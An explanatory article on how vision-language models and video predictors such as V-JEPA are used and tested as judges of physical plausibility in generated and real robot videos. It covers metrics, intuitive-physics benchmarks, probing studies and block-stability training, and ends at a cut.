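# Can vision-language models judge whether a video obeys physics?

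## What a judge of physical consistency has to do

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images or video frames together with text and answers in text. Researchers now use VLMs as judges of whether videos obey the laws of physics. A judge is a model that gives a verdict or score on a video that something else made or recorded. Suppose a video generator, a model that produces video from a text prompt, a starting image or both, has made a five-second clip of a robot arm picking up a cup. The arm looks real, the lighting is right, and the clip ends with the gripper holding the cup. But the cup starts sliding towards the gripper about a third of a second before the gripper reaches it. A VLM asked whether this clip is physically plausible should answer no.

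*RoboProbe* (Yang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "contact fidelity" for the rule that an object should start to move only after the robot touches it. Annotators found the rule broken in 311 of 754 generated robot clips. Each of these is a violation, an event that could not happen in the real world. To catch one, a judge has to establish when the object began to move, when the gripper touched it, and which came first. The moment of contact is hard to establish because a gripper that passes in front of an object overlaps it in the image without touching it.

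### Why people want automatic judges

Much of the demand for such judges comes from robotics, where a video generator can serve as a world model. Given a robot's action or instruction, it generates a video predicting what will happen next. A rollout is a video, recorded or generated, of a robot attempting a task. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 systems that score robot behaviour and lists uses that start well before a robot moves and continue while it is working.

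Developers want to use a judge to rank video generators. *Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World* (2026) does this by giving a model a grid of key frames from each clip and asking about floating objects, objects that pass through each other, and objects that suddenly appear. They also want to filter synthetic training data, because a robot trained on the cup clip would learn from a grasp that never took place. A judge can also check a robot's plan. A world model generates a rollout for each candidate action, and the judge picks the best one. Finally, a judge can watch a real robot at work. Wan and colleagues point out that it often has to reach a verdict before the task is over, because one wrong action can ruin the task or damage the hardware.

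People could do all of this, but they are slow and expensive, which makes an automatic judge attractive. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) reports that a VLM fine-tuned on human ratings gave the same score as the human on 87.8% of more than 5,000 rollouts. That figure is less impressive if two raters would often agree by chance.

### From video file to verdict

A VLM usually receives only a sample of a video's frames. Gemini models take one frame per second by default, according to Google's documentation. At that rate, a model receives only about five of the 120 frames in the cup clip, which runs at 24 frames per second, and it can miss a brief event between them. Molmo2, an open model (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), takes two frames per second, up to a normal training limit of 128 frames. For longer videos it spaces the frames evenly, and it always includes the last one. People who build judges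 often choose their own sampling method. *Dream.exe* (2026) arranges six frames in a single grid image, while *RoboWorld* (2026) splits a rollout in two and supplies 15 frames from each half. Some recent Gemini models also have an "agentic" mode, in which the model chooses which parts of the video to load and at what frame rate.

A vision encoder then cuts each frame into a grid of patches and turns every patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes it. Motamed, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *TRAVL* that two common encoders, CLIP and SigLIP, use grids of 16 × 16 and 27 × 27 patches, which give 256 and 729 vectors per frame. They also note as a weakness that most VLMs encode each frame separately, so the vectors for a frame describe where the cup is but not where it was a moment earlier.

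A small network called the projector then converts these vectors into visual tokens, which the language model can process alongside words. The projector often merges neighbouring vectors to reduce the number of tokens. Molmo2 pools each 3 × 3 block of patches in a video frame into one token, and the models in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) compress each 2 × 2 block into one. Gemini uses 66 or 258 tokens per frame, depending on the resolution setting, so the cup clip takes about 1,300 tokens at the higher setting. Merging may make contact especially hard to judge, because a gap of a few pixels between gripper and cup can lie inside a single token.

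The language model receives the visual tokens in order, the time of each frame as text, and the question. In this design, the language model has to compare the frames. For example, it has to detect from still images that a cup moved left between one second and two seconds, before the gripper reached it.

The answer can come out as ordinary text. The prompt in *Dream.exe* asks for a reason and a score from 1 to 5, and it instructs the VLM to give a 1 or 2 if an object moves with the gripper "without clear physical contact or closure". The other option is to read a probability off the model. Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a number called a logit to every token it could write next. *SAGE* (2026), which uses VLMs to match images to word meanings, compares the logits ℓ of "yes" and "no" (adding up spelling variants such as "Yes" and "YES"):

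$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{no}}}}$$

With logits of 2 for "yes" and 1 for "no", the probability of "yes" is 0.73. *WBench* (2026) uses probabilities for ratings too. It rescales the probabilities of the words Perfect, Good, Fair, Poor and Bad to add up to 1, then uses them as weights to average the scores 5 to 1. A clip with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.10 scores 2.65, whereas a plain text answer would have been "Poor". *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) also uses the spread of the probabilities, and treats a concentrated distribution as a sign of more confidence than a flat one.

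All this requires access to the logits. Without it, a user can ask the VLM to write a probability in its answer, as Yang and colleagues do with Gemini, but that number is generated text and may not match the probability computed from the logits.

### Four different questions

"Is this video all right?" can mean at least four things: whether the event could happen at all, how badly it breaks physics if it couldn't, whether the robot did its task, and whether the situation is safe. A video can easily do well on one of these questions and badly on another, as four invented clips show.

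| Clip | Possible? | How badly does it break physics? | Task done? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated: the cup slides to the gripper before contact, and the arm lifts it as instructed | No | Moderately | Yes | Yes |
| Generated: the arm lifts the wrong cup, with faultless contact | Yes | Not at all | No | Yes |
| Recorded: the gripper loses its hold and the cup smashes on the floor | Yes | Not at all | No | No |
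| Recorded: the arm sets down a cup of boiling water where it was told to, within a toddler's reach | Yes | Not at all | Yes | No |

Human ratings of a generated clip can also differ between physics and instruction following. *RoboJudge* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2026) had people score 800 clips from 1 to 5 on each. One clip of a robot that fails to pack an object got 4 for physics and 2 for following the instruction. Another, in which a human hand completes an insertion while the objects change in ways they shouldn't, got 3 for physics and 5 for following the instruction. Ma and colleagues also ranked 17 generators with a judge they had trained, and found that several produced plausible motion but often failed the task.

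Judges of task success are often given instructions that a judge of physics would have to ignore. In *World-Gymnast* (2026), a VLM returns 1 if the robot in a generated rollout completed the instruction and 0 if not, and its prompt includes a warning that the video may contain artifacts. *WorldArena* (2026) also allows for deformed objects and shifting colours. These allowances are reasonable for testing whether the robot's control policy, the program that chooses its actions, succeeded. But a judge could follow these instructions correctly and still pass the cup clip.

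The "yes" for task success in the first row of the table describes only the generated video. A real cup would have stayed where it was, so a real gripper making the same movements might have missed it. Wan and colleagues therefore hold that a generated rollout needs two judgments, one on whether the policy succeeded and one on whether the video is faithful. If the video shows a success where the real robot would have failed, the policy looks better than it is.

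*Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) has the VLM record each judgment in a separate field. The VLM first states what caused the outcome (for example, the robot pushed or grasped the object, or the object teleported or moved by itself). It then states whether the task succeeded and whether there was contact, and rates the realism of the physics from 1 to 5. This order is meant to tie the success verdict to the process as well as the last frame. But when the system picks the best of several rollouts, it ranks them by success and uses realism only to break ties.

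The possible/impossible question and the severity question suit different jobs. A filter needs a yes or no for each clip. Someone comparing two generators that both make mistakes needs to know which one's mistakes are worse, and a yes/no verdict doesn't show that. Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier tests in *PhysVista* for stopping at a binary verdict, and add tasks that require the VLM to score or compare videos.

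The first two questions do not apply to real footage. The recorded events happened, so unedited footage from a working camera cannot violate physics. Yang and colleagues therefore treat 130 real robot demonstrations as free of violations without annotating them. Any flag on those clips counts as an error, and Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest VLM they tested, flagged 8.5% of them for impossible contact and 15.7% for a robot that changed shape.

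A judge of real footage therefore has to recognise failures or predict harm instead. Recognising a failure means comparing what happened with what the robot was supposed to do. Predicting harm means working out what could happen next. For example, a cup can stand half over the edge of a table, but a useful judge would predict that it will fall if the robot's arm brushes against it.

### How to measure a judge

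A miss is a violation that the judge passes, and a false alarm is a physically consistent video that it flags. Suppose a judge sees 100 clips, 40 with violations and 60 without. If it flags 30 of the 40 and 6 of the 60, its miss rate is 25%, its false-alarm rate is 10%, and 30 of its 36 flags are right. With the same error rates on 1,000 clips, of which only 40 contain a violation, it still catches 30 but also flags 96 of the 960 consistent clips, so about three in four of its flags are wrong. The share of wrong flags rises because violations are rarer, as one would hope they are in the output of a good generator.

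Chance level is the score expected from guessing, which is 50% for a yes/no question on a balanced set and 14.3% for a question with seven options. A judge can score near chance overall even if it does very well on half of the test. Motamed and colleagues tested the VLM LLaVA-NeXT on 150 real videos and 150 generated videos with violations. It labelled 98.7% of the real videos correctly but only 10% of the generated ones, for an overall accuracy of 54%. It called most videos "plausible" whether or not they contained violations. Researchers call this tendency response bias and distinguish it from sensitivity, which is how well a judge tells videos with violations from those without.

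Random guessing can also be too low a baseline. Motamed and colleagues found that GPT-4o, given no video, scored 51.2% on an older test with five options per question, where chance is 20%. It presumably used clues in the wording. Two raters will also often agree by chance when one answer is much more common than the rest. The *GigaWorld-1* judge, with its 87.8% exact agreement, scored 0.73 on weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

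A judge that gives each clip a violation score can be made stricter or more lenient by moving the threshold, which changes its miss and false-alarm rates. AUROC measures the judge across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random violating video gets a higher violation score than a random physically sound one, with ties counted as half. Suppose two violating clips score 0.9 and 0.4, and three physically sound clips score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The violating clip has the higher score in five of the six pairs (0.4 against 0.6 is the exception), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 4 Argon averaged 0.828 over the five types of violation that Yang and colleagues tested, close to the value in this example. Anyone deploying the judge still has to choose a threshold, which AUROC does not determine.

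When humans have given graded scores, the usual measure is the Pearson correlation, r, which shows how closely the judge's scores rise and fall with theirs:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Here x and y are the human and judge scores for each clip, and the barred letters are their averages. If people rate four clips 1, 2, 4 and 5 and the judge gives them 2, 1, 5 and 4, the top of the fraction is 8 and the bottom is 10, so r is 0.8. The measure ranges from -1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.

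Pearson correlation ignores a constant shift. If people give three clips 1, 2 and 3 and the judge gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1 even though every score is two points too high. Ma and colleagues therefore also report how often a judge gives exactly the human score. Of the 29 existing judges they compared, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest correlation with people on physics, at 0.611, but it matched the human score on only 24.5% of clips, where random guessing on a five-point scale gets 20%. Seed-2.1-Lite, a ByteDance model, had a slightly lower correlation, 0.590, but matched the human score on 38.5% of clips. Either judge could work for ranking clips, but Seed-2.1-Lite looks like the better choice for throwing out every clip that people would rate below 3.

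## Object permanence, continuity and solidity

A robot arm often blocks the camera's view of the objects it is handling. In a generated clip, a cup may be missing when the arm moves away, or may have turned into a bowl. To catch such errors, a judge needs to know some basic rules about how objects behave. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on four of these rules.

| Rule | Meaning | Example of a violation |
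|---|---|---|
| Permanence | Objects do not appear from nowhere or vanish, and they still exist while hidden | A cup is gone after the arm passes in front of it |
| Immutability | Objects keep their shape, size and colour | A mug goes behind the arm and a bowl comes out |
| Continuity | Objects move along an unbroken path | A cup jumps from one side of the table to the other |
| Solidity | Two objects cannot occupy the same space | A gripper finger passes through the side of a cup |

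### From infants to AI models

These rules come from research on infants. In 1985 the psychologists Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung backwards, like a drawbridge, towards a box. The screen either stopped when it reached the box or, in the impossible event, kept going through the space where the box should have been. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, which suggests they expected the hidden box to still be there. Spelke and colleagues set out the principles of continuity and solidity in a 1992 paper, *Origins of knowledge*.

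Psychologists call this method violation of expectation. It compares reactions to a possible event and a closely matched impossible one. Longer looking does not prove physical knowledge, because an infant may find one scene more interesting. Experimenters reduce this problem with habituation trials, as Garrido, Ballas and colleagues note in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025). In these trials, the infant first watches similar events until they are familiar.

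Because a VLM has no gaze to measure, Jassim, Holubar and colleagues turned the method into a yes/no test in *GRASP* (2024). They recreated 16 experiments in a game engine, using simple objects such as balls and cubes, and made 128 plausible and 128 implausible videos of each. The experiments cover the four rules above as well as gravity, support, inertia and collision. The researchers tell the VLM that the video comes from a simulator and ask whether something in it, such as the path of the ball, is plausible.

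Some of the videos could break either of two rules. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen that also hides a barrier, then reappears on the far side of the barrier. It either passed through the barrier, which would break solidity, or jumped past it, which would break continuity, and the video doesn't show which. A separate score for each rule is therefore only approximate.

The VLMs that Jassim and colleagues tested, which had 7 or 13 billion parameters, scored at or below the chance level of 50%. People scored about 80%, and some of their errors came from one inertia experiment in which they could not see that a ball bounced off at the wrong angle. The VLMs also failed much simpler questions, such as which way a ball was rolling, so it was hard to tell whether they were failing at physics. When the researchers described the physics experiments in words instead, GPT-4 got 75.0% right,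 so at least one language model of the time could apply many of the rules.

### Sets of four videos

A model can also pass a physics test without using any physics. If balls in the impossible videos tended to move in straight lines, a model could score well by flagging straight lines. IntPhys 2 prevents this by grouping its videos into sets of four, a design it takes from the original IntPhys test of 2018. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a brick on it:

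| | The ball changes course | The ball goes straight on |
|---|---|---|
| Brick on the path | Possible | Impossible |
| Clear path | Impossible | Possible |

A judge will get two of the four videos right if it looks only at the ball's motion, looks only for the brick, or always gives the same answer. To do better, it has to combine what was in the ball's path with what the ball did.

The videos last about ten seconds, and something usually interrupts the view. In some scenes, a cup or a sheet of fabric covers the object. In others, the camera shows the inside of a box, turns away and comes back, and the object inside may have changed. A judge has to remember what was visible before the interruption, as it would when a robot arm blocks the view.

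Bordes and colleagues tested people and models on a main set of 1,012 videos and a held-out set of 344. The table gives the percentage correct. The two V-JEPA models predict video and do not answer in text.

| | Main set | Held-out set | Original IntPhys |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.4 | 92.4 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6 | 56.1 | 56.4 |
| GPT-4o | 53.8 | 53.2 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52.3 | 52.1 | 55.8 |
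| Qwen2.5-VL | 52.3 | 49.1 | – |
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.5 | 56.4 | 87.2 |
| V-JEPA | 53.8 | 54.7 | 98.3 |

The main-set scores overstate the models' ability because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times, varying settings such as the prompt and the number of frames, and reported the best run. Someone who guessed on all 1,012 videos 12 times would get a best score of about 52.6% on average. Qwen2.5-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better than that, and a guesser would match GPT-4o's score in roughly one such series out of ten. Gemini 2.5 Flash probably did better than guessing. It also scored 56.1% in its only run on the held-out set, which a guesser would match about one time in 70. But it was still wrong about 44% of those videos, which makes it of little practical use as a judge.

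Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on permanence with a fixed camera (64.4%) and on immutability with a moving one (64.0%). On continuity and solidity it scored between 54.8% and 56.4%. These groups contain only 104 to 188 videos each, and the researchers again picked the best run for each group, so a gap of a few points means little.

The scores also depended on things that should not matter. Rewording the prompt could change a model's accuracy a lot, and the best prompt for one model was not always the best for another. Bordes and colleagues rendered each video in a small calibration set three times, with differences in the clouds that people would hardly notice, and even these could change a model's verdict.

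All of these models are now old. Developers can submit a newer model's answers for the held-out set to Meta's *Leaderboard*, and Meta keeps the correct answers private. Other evidence suggests that VLMs have improved. Gemini 4 Argon reached an AUROC of 0.919 on object persistence in Yang and colleagues' generated robot clips. That result uses a different measure and different videos, so it isn't equivalent to a score on IntPhys 2, but it makes the 2025 results a poor guide to the best current models.

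### Where the information gets lost

A VLM could fail these tests because its vision encoder doesn't pick up the violation or because its language model doesn't use what the encoder supplies. In *Pixels to Principles*, Ballout, Jassim and Bruni (2025) tried to determine which was the cause in nine open VLMs from three families.

By then, VLMs could answer the basic questions that earlier models had failed. The largest Qwen2.5-VL averaged 99.7% on colour, shape, movement and direction when the researchers read its answers from the logits. But in the physics tests, no model averaged more than 54% on GRASP, and the best scores on IntPhys 2 were around 52%. An inability to recognise basic features could no longer explain the failure, at least for Qwen2.5-VL.

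Ballout and colleagues then trained probes, which are small classifiers that learn to predict from a model's internal vectors whether a video is plausible. If a probe succeeds on new videos, the vectors must contain information about the answer, even if the model answers wrongly. The researchers took vectors from the vision encoder, from just after the projector, and from the last layer of the language model. At each point they averaged all the vectors for a video into one.

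On GRASP, the probe of the vision encoder reached 85.0% for the largest InternVL 2.5 and 80.2% for the smallest LLaVA-OneVision. It did better than a probe of the language model in all nine models, even when the prompt spelled out what would count as a violation. The probes of the language model still beat chance, but the models' own answers mostly did not. So some of the information is lost on the way through the model, and much of what remains does not affect the answer. Ballout and colleagues attribute this to poor alignment between vision and language.

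That 85.0% may overstate how much the encoder has learned about physics. The researchers trained each probe on 80% of the videos and tested it on another 10% from the same 16 experiments, so a probe could learn what the impossible version of each experiment tends to look like. Garrido and colleagues found a related problem in GRASP. Untrained networks with random weights scored above chance on some of its tests by picking up accidental visual clues.

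On IntPhys 2, by contrast, probes of both the vision encoder and the language model performed at chance. Better alignment would not help there, because the probes detected nothing in the encoder's output that the language model could use.

### Prediction error as surprise

Garrido and colleagues took another approach, closer to the infant experiments. They used V-JEPA, a video model from Meta that is trained on videos with large blocks masked out. An encoder turns the visible parts into vectors, and a second network, the predictor, estimates the vectors for the masked parts. The correct vectors come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which processes the whole video. The model never has to reproduce pixels, so it can ignore details that are impossible to predict, such as the exact flutter of a leaf.

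To test the trained model, the researchers give it the first few frames of a video and have it predict the vectors for the next few. They then compare the prediction with the vectors for the frames that actually follow:

$$S_t = \lVert \hat{z}_t - z_t \rVert_1$$

Here ẑ is the prediction made at time t, z is the actual result, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences. If the prediction is (0.2, 0.5) and the result is (0.1, 0.9), S is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. Garrido and colleagues call S "surprise". A ball that fails to come out from behind a screen should produce a higher S than one that comes out on time. A whole video's score is either the average or the maximum of S over time.

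V-JEPA gave the higher average surprise to the impossible video in 98% of pairs from the original IntPhys. The figure was 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab, a set of real videos. V-JEPA was not trained to detect violations, and a version trained on only 128 hours of video still did clearly better than chance. On solidity, however, V-JEPA was not significantly better than an untrained network on either GRASP or InfLevel-lab. The InfLevel-lab result is not a fair test, because the model did not see an earlier clip that it needed. The GRASP result is more worrying for anyone who wants to detect errors such as a gripper passing through a cup. Garrido and colleagues suggest that interactions between objects may be too rare in the training videos, or too fast for the frame rate.

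On IntPhys 2, V-JEPA's score fell from 98.3% to 53.8%, and the score of V-JEPA 2, its larger successor, fell from 87.2% to 57.5%. Limited memory is one likely reason. The original V-JEPA did best with windows of 16 frames at six frames per second, which is less than three seconds, and many objects in IntPhys 2 stay hidden for longer. But V-JEPA 2 did best with a window of eight seconds and still scored only 57.5%. Bordes and colleagues also plotted V-JEPA's surprise over time for one simple scene, using a window long enough to include the hidden ball. Surprise rose when the ball rolled into view and sped up. When the ball should have reappeared, surprise was no higher in the impossible videos than in the possible ones.

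More training video does not seem to fix this. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) found that V-JEPA 2 scored 52% on IntPhys 2 after training on more than 1.7 million hours of video. A V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours scored 54%, and one trained on 472 hours of footage from cameras on children's heads scored 50%. In the pairs the researchers plotted, the surprise curves for the possible and impossible videos were nearly the same, so a verdict based on average surprise can depend on noise.

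### Judging a video that has no twin

V-JEPA's 98%, which looks far better than any VLM's result, comes from matched pairs of videos. The model only had to give the impossible video a higher score than the possible one. Someone monitoring a robot or filtering generated clips has to judge a single video without a matching one to compare it with.

Garrido and colleagues report that the violation raised average surprise by about 0.008 in the permanence videos of the original IntPhys. Surprise also varies with the content of the scene, and they report a standard deviation of 0.012 to 0.016 from one video to another. This variation can easily hide the effect of the violation, but comparing a video with its twin largely cancels it out, because the two have almost the same content. If the scores follow a bell curve, an impossible video outscores its own twin about 89% of the time but outscores a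 random possible video only about 65% of the time, so the AUROC for single videos would be about 0.65.

Maximum surprise works better than average surprise for single videos because it depends on the most surprising moment rather than the whole scene. With the maximum, the same calculation gives an AUROC of about 0.86 for permanence, 0.85 for constant shape and 0.71 for continuity. V-JEPA also used this measure to match or beat people recruited online on the private test set of IntPhys. Surprise can therefore identify impossible videos without a matched video for comparison, at least in simple scenes.

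The pairing also does not explain why V-JEPA beat the VLMs of that time on the original IntPhys, because Garrido and colleagues showed Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro both videos and asked which one was impossible. Both models stayed close to chance. Qwen2-VL often gave each video a probability of around 0.5. Gemini refused to choose in 10–15% of cases, which the researchers counted as errors.

V-JEPA 2 scored two points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash on IntPhys 2, but the two models were probably tested differently. Gemini judged each video alone, while V-JEPA 2's score appears to come from comparing videos in pairs. Its 57.51% is exactly what 291 correct pairs out of 506 would give, and Bordes and colleagues use average surprise by default, which suits pairs. They also report that the predictive models scored closer to chance when judging single videos. V-JEPA 2 may therefore have been no better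 than Gemini, and possibly worse, at the single-video judgments an overseer would need. The human score may also reflect some comparison between videos. People rated one video at a time in random order, but each rater saw all four videos in a set and could have compared them from memory.

Robot footage would make the problem harder, because surprise rises with ordinary movement. A threshold low enough to catch a vanishing cup might also flag every fast swing of the robot's arm. Developers who use V-JEPA as a reward for video generators face the same problem, since two clips made from the same starting image can differ in many ways unrelated to physics.

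### What trained probes can recover

Video models can also be tested without measuring surprise. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the internal vectors of several video models, without changing the models themselves. The models included three versions of V-JEPA, two versions of VideoMAE (which learns by reconstructing masked pixels), and the video generator LTX-Video.

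For IntPhys 2, the researchers used 151 sets of four videos for training and 51 for testing. They counted a set as correct only if both possible videos got a higher plausibility score than both impossible ones. There are six ways to pick the top two out of four, so random guessing gets about 17% of sets right. The best probe of VideoMAE got 73.9% of the sets right, averaged over three training runs, and the best probe of V-JEPA 2 got 66.0%. LTX-Video reached about 50%. The highest accuracy on single videos was 82.8%, in one run with V-JEPA 2.

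This is much better than the 57.5% that V-JEPA 2 achieved through surprise, and it doesn't require a twin. The vectors evidently contain information about violations that prediction error does not reveal. When Punzo and colleagues trained the same type of probe on scrambled labels, its score fell to around chance, so the original probe did not succeed merely because it was flexible enough to fit anything.

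The result also helps explain why Ballout and colleagues found nothing on IntPhys 2. The encoder is a more likely cause than their decision to average all of a video's vectors into one. Averaging discards much of the timing, but the simplest probes in the 2026 study also used averaged vectors and still got 31% to 51% of the sets right. V-JEPA and VideoMAE process many frames together, while most VLMs encode each frame separately and leave the comparison to the language model. A VLM with a video encoder might do better, although its language model would still have to learn to use the extra information.

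One reason for caution is that the probes were trained on labelled examples from IntPhys 2, the same benchmark used to test them. IntPhys 2 contains many variations on a limited number of hand-made situations. For example, in ten of its permanence sets a rotating cup hides an object, in settings such as a desert and a parking garage. Punzo and colleagues kept each set of four videos together when they split the data, but did not keep whole situations out of training. A probe that has learned how the rotating cup should behave in a desert may therefore do well when the cup is in a parking garage, but fail in an unfamiliar situation, such as one with a robot arm.

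The other concerns what the probes pick up. Punzo and colleagues shuffled the frames of the test videos, which destroys the order of events. This cut the score of the best V-JEPA 2 probe by 23.5 percentage points, but two of the three V-JEPA 2.1 probes scored exactly the same as before. Replacing each video with one repeated frame lowered every probe's score, so the probes did need several different frames. Shuffling may not have affected those two probes because order often doesn't matter in these videos. If some frames show a ball in a box and others show the same box empty, and nothing could have moved the ball, something impossible has happened whichever frames came first. In a robot video, however, an arm may have lifted the ball out between the two views. A judge then needs the frames in the right order to tell whether the arm reached the ball before it disappeared.

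## Support and the laws of motion

When a robot arm lets go of a cup, the cup should stay where it is if a table is under it and fall if nothing is. Support is whatever holds an object up against gravity. An object stays up only if its centre of mass, the point where its weight balances, is above the area it rests on, so a cup that stands too far over the edge of a table will tip off even though it is touching the table.

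In a stack, everything above a given block has to balance on that block. Suppose each block in a tower sits 0.3 block-widths to the right of the one below. Any two neighbouring blocks would balance on their own, since a single block tips only when its offset is more than half a width. With three blocks, the upper two have a joint centre of mass 0.45 widths to the right of the bottom block's centre, so the tower stands. With four, the joint centre of mass of the upper three is at 0.6 widths, past the bottom block's edge, so the tower falls. A judge that checked only neighbouring blocks would wrongly expect the four-block tower to stand.

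To judge a still scene, a model has to predict whether something will fall. A video shows what happened, but the model still has to judge whether the outcome and the motion are physically correct. For example, a generated tower may collapse when it should but fall too slowly.

### Training models on block towers

Researchers have long used pictures of block towers to study how people and machines judge support. In *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models* (2025), Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues made towers of two to seven coloured blocks in a physics simulator, about half of them stable. They trained two small VLMs, versions of Qwen2-VL with 2 and 7 billion parameters, to predict whether a tower would fall.

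Before training, the models did about as well as guessing. After training on 10,000 images of towers with two to four blocks, they got 68% to 83% right on new towers of the same heights. People got 62% to 71% right on towers of those heights and 56% on towers of seven blocks.

The skill transferred to taller towers, though accuracy dropped as blocks were added. It transferred poorly to photographs of real wooden towers, where the larger model beat chance only on towers of four blocks. It did not transfer to pyramids where the question was whether other blocks would fall if the one red block were removed, although this also requires judging the stability of the remaining blocks. Models trained on both tasks did well on both, so they were capable of learning both.

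One possible explanation is that the models had only looked at towers and never built any. Children learn about blocks partly by stacking them and watching them fall. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, tested this idea with a newer model, Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion parameters. In one task, the model saw a tower whose top block was off-centre and gave a number that moved the block left or right. Its reward depended on the result:

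$$R = \begin{cases} 20\,e^{-d^2} & \text{if the tower stands} \\ 2\,e^{-d^2} - 2 & \text{if it falls} \end{cases}$$

d is the distance between the block's final position and the best one. The model made 16 attempts per image, and training strengthened whatever led to above-average rewards. A comparison model learned only from examples of correct answers. Other models learned to judge stability, or to move a block sideways from the floor to a position above the tower's centre.

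The table shows how each model did on its own task and on the others. The first number in each cell is for trial and error and the second is for learning from examples. Stability scores are out of 1, and the others are out of 20.

| Test | Trained to judge stability | Trained to centre the top block | Trained to move the floor block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge stability | 0.94 / 0.97 | 0.79 / 0.62 | 0.50 / 0.60 |
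| Centre the top block | 10.6 / 12.2 | 20.0 / 20.0 | 0.0 / -0.1 |
| Move the floor block | -0.4 / -0.4 | -0.2 / -0.3 | 20.0 / 20.0 |

(For the 0.79, the text of the paper has 0.62, but two of its tables have 0.79.)

Trial and error gave no clear advantage. The most striking failure involved the last two tasks, which both require a number that moves a block over the centre of the tower and differ mainly in how far away the block starts. A model with a perfect score on one scored about zero on the other, so it had not learned anything as general as "put the block above the middle".

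On 100 photographs of real towers, the models trained to judge stability got 60 and 59 right, below the human average. Someone guessing would get 60 or more about one time in 35. A model given the results of two earlier moves learned to choose a third, but it still could not do the same task from a single image.

Probes could read a tower's stability from the models' internal vectors at every layer, even before the training. Ballout and colleagues found something similar for plausibility in simple videos. But Schulze Buschoff and colleagues point out that a few pixels along the middle of these images are enough to predict stability, so the probes may have relied on that shortcut. An older model, Qwen2.5-VL, provides better evidence that the models learned something general. After training on centring blocks, it learned to judge stability faster than a model without that training.

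These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and trained them on very narrow tasks, so a larger model with more varied training might do better. Still, a judge trained on simulated accidents may not work on real footage, even if it is nearly perfect in the simulator.

Some errors about support may actually be errors of perception. *ViSTR-Bench* (2026) includes a task about removing a block from a Jenga tower. In one sample of model reasoning, the block being removed is the middle one of three, so the outer two may hold the tower up. In another, the left block is already missing, so the tower will collapse. Both arguments use reasonable physics but differ about which blocks are there.

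### Support in generated video

*WorldBench* (Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests video generators on support, which gives some idea of the errors a judge will face. Each generator continues a video from its opening. Software then outlines the objects in the generated and the true continuation and scores their overlap from 0 to 1. The support scenes involve dominoes, a ball and a block on a ramp, and a falling object and a table.

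On real footage, five versions of Nvidia's Cosmos generator scored between 0.64 and 0.76 on support, but no higher than 0.38 on motion or object permanence. The higher scores may not mean that they handle support well, because a supported object mostly stays put, and a generator that keeps it still will get a high overlap. In simulated scenes with dominoes, where objects are supposed to fall over, Cosmos models scored only 0.16 to 0.49.

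Upadhyay and colleagues also measured gravity in generated videos. Falling objects usually followed a realistic path but accelerated at the wrong rate. In simulated scenes of free fall, their average acceleration was 5.8 metres per second squared in videos from Kling 3.0 and 1.2 in videos from Runway Gen-4.5, compared with the correct figure of 9.8. To check their method on real recordings, the researchers used a calibrated camera, a checkerboard in the background, and objects at a known distance, none of which are available to a judge of an ordinary generated clip.

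### Comparing two objects in one scene

Without a known scale, nobody can determine an absolute speed from a video. Suppose a ball falls 200 pixels from rest in half a second. If each pixel covers 6.1 millimetres, the ball fell 1.22 metres and accelerated at 9.8 metres per second squared, which matches gravity on Earth. If the scene is half that size, the acceleration was 4.9. Slow-motion playback causes the same ambiguity.

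*Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by putting two objects in the same scene. Changing the scale or playback speed affects both objects equally, so certain relations between them must still hold. For example, if one pendulum is four times as long as another, each of its swings should take twice as long, whatever the size of the scene.

Another of their tests has two blocks of the same material but different mass, which slide down equal ramps. Gravity pulls a block of mass m down with a force mg. On a ramp at angle θ, the part of this force that points down the slope is mg sin θ, and the part that presses the block against the ramp is mg cos θ. Friction opposes the sliding. It equals the pressing force times μ, a number that depends on the two surfaces. By Newton's second law, mass times acceleration equals the total force along the slope:

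$$ma = mg\sin\theta - \mu mg\cos\theta$$

Every term contains m, so it cancels:

$$a = g(\sin\theta - \mu\cos\theta)$$

A block that starts from rest covers a ramp of length L in time t, where L = ½at². Therefore

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2L}{g(\sin\theta - \mu\cos\theta)}}$$

Mass does not appear in this formula either, so the two blocks must arrive together. On a one-metre ramp at 30 degrees with μ = 0.2, a block takes 0.79 seconds whether it weighs 100 grams or a kilogram. In slow motion both blocks would appear to take longer, but they would still arrive together. This assumes that both blocks start at the same moment and that air resistance is negligible.

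### Can VLMs detect a broken relation?

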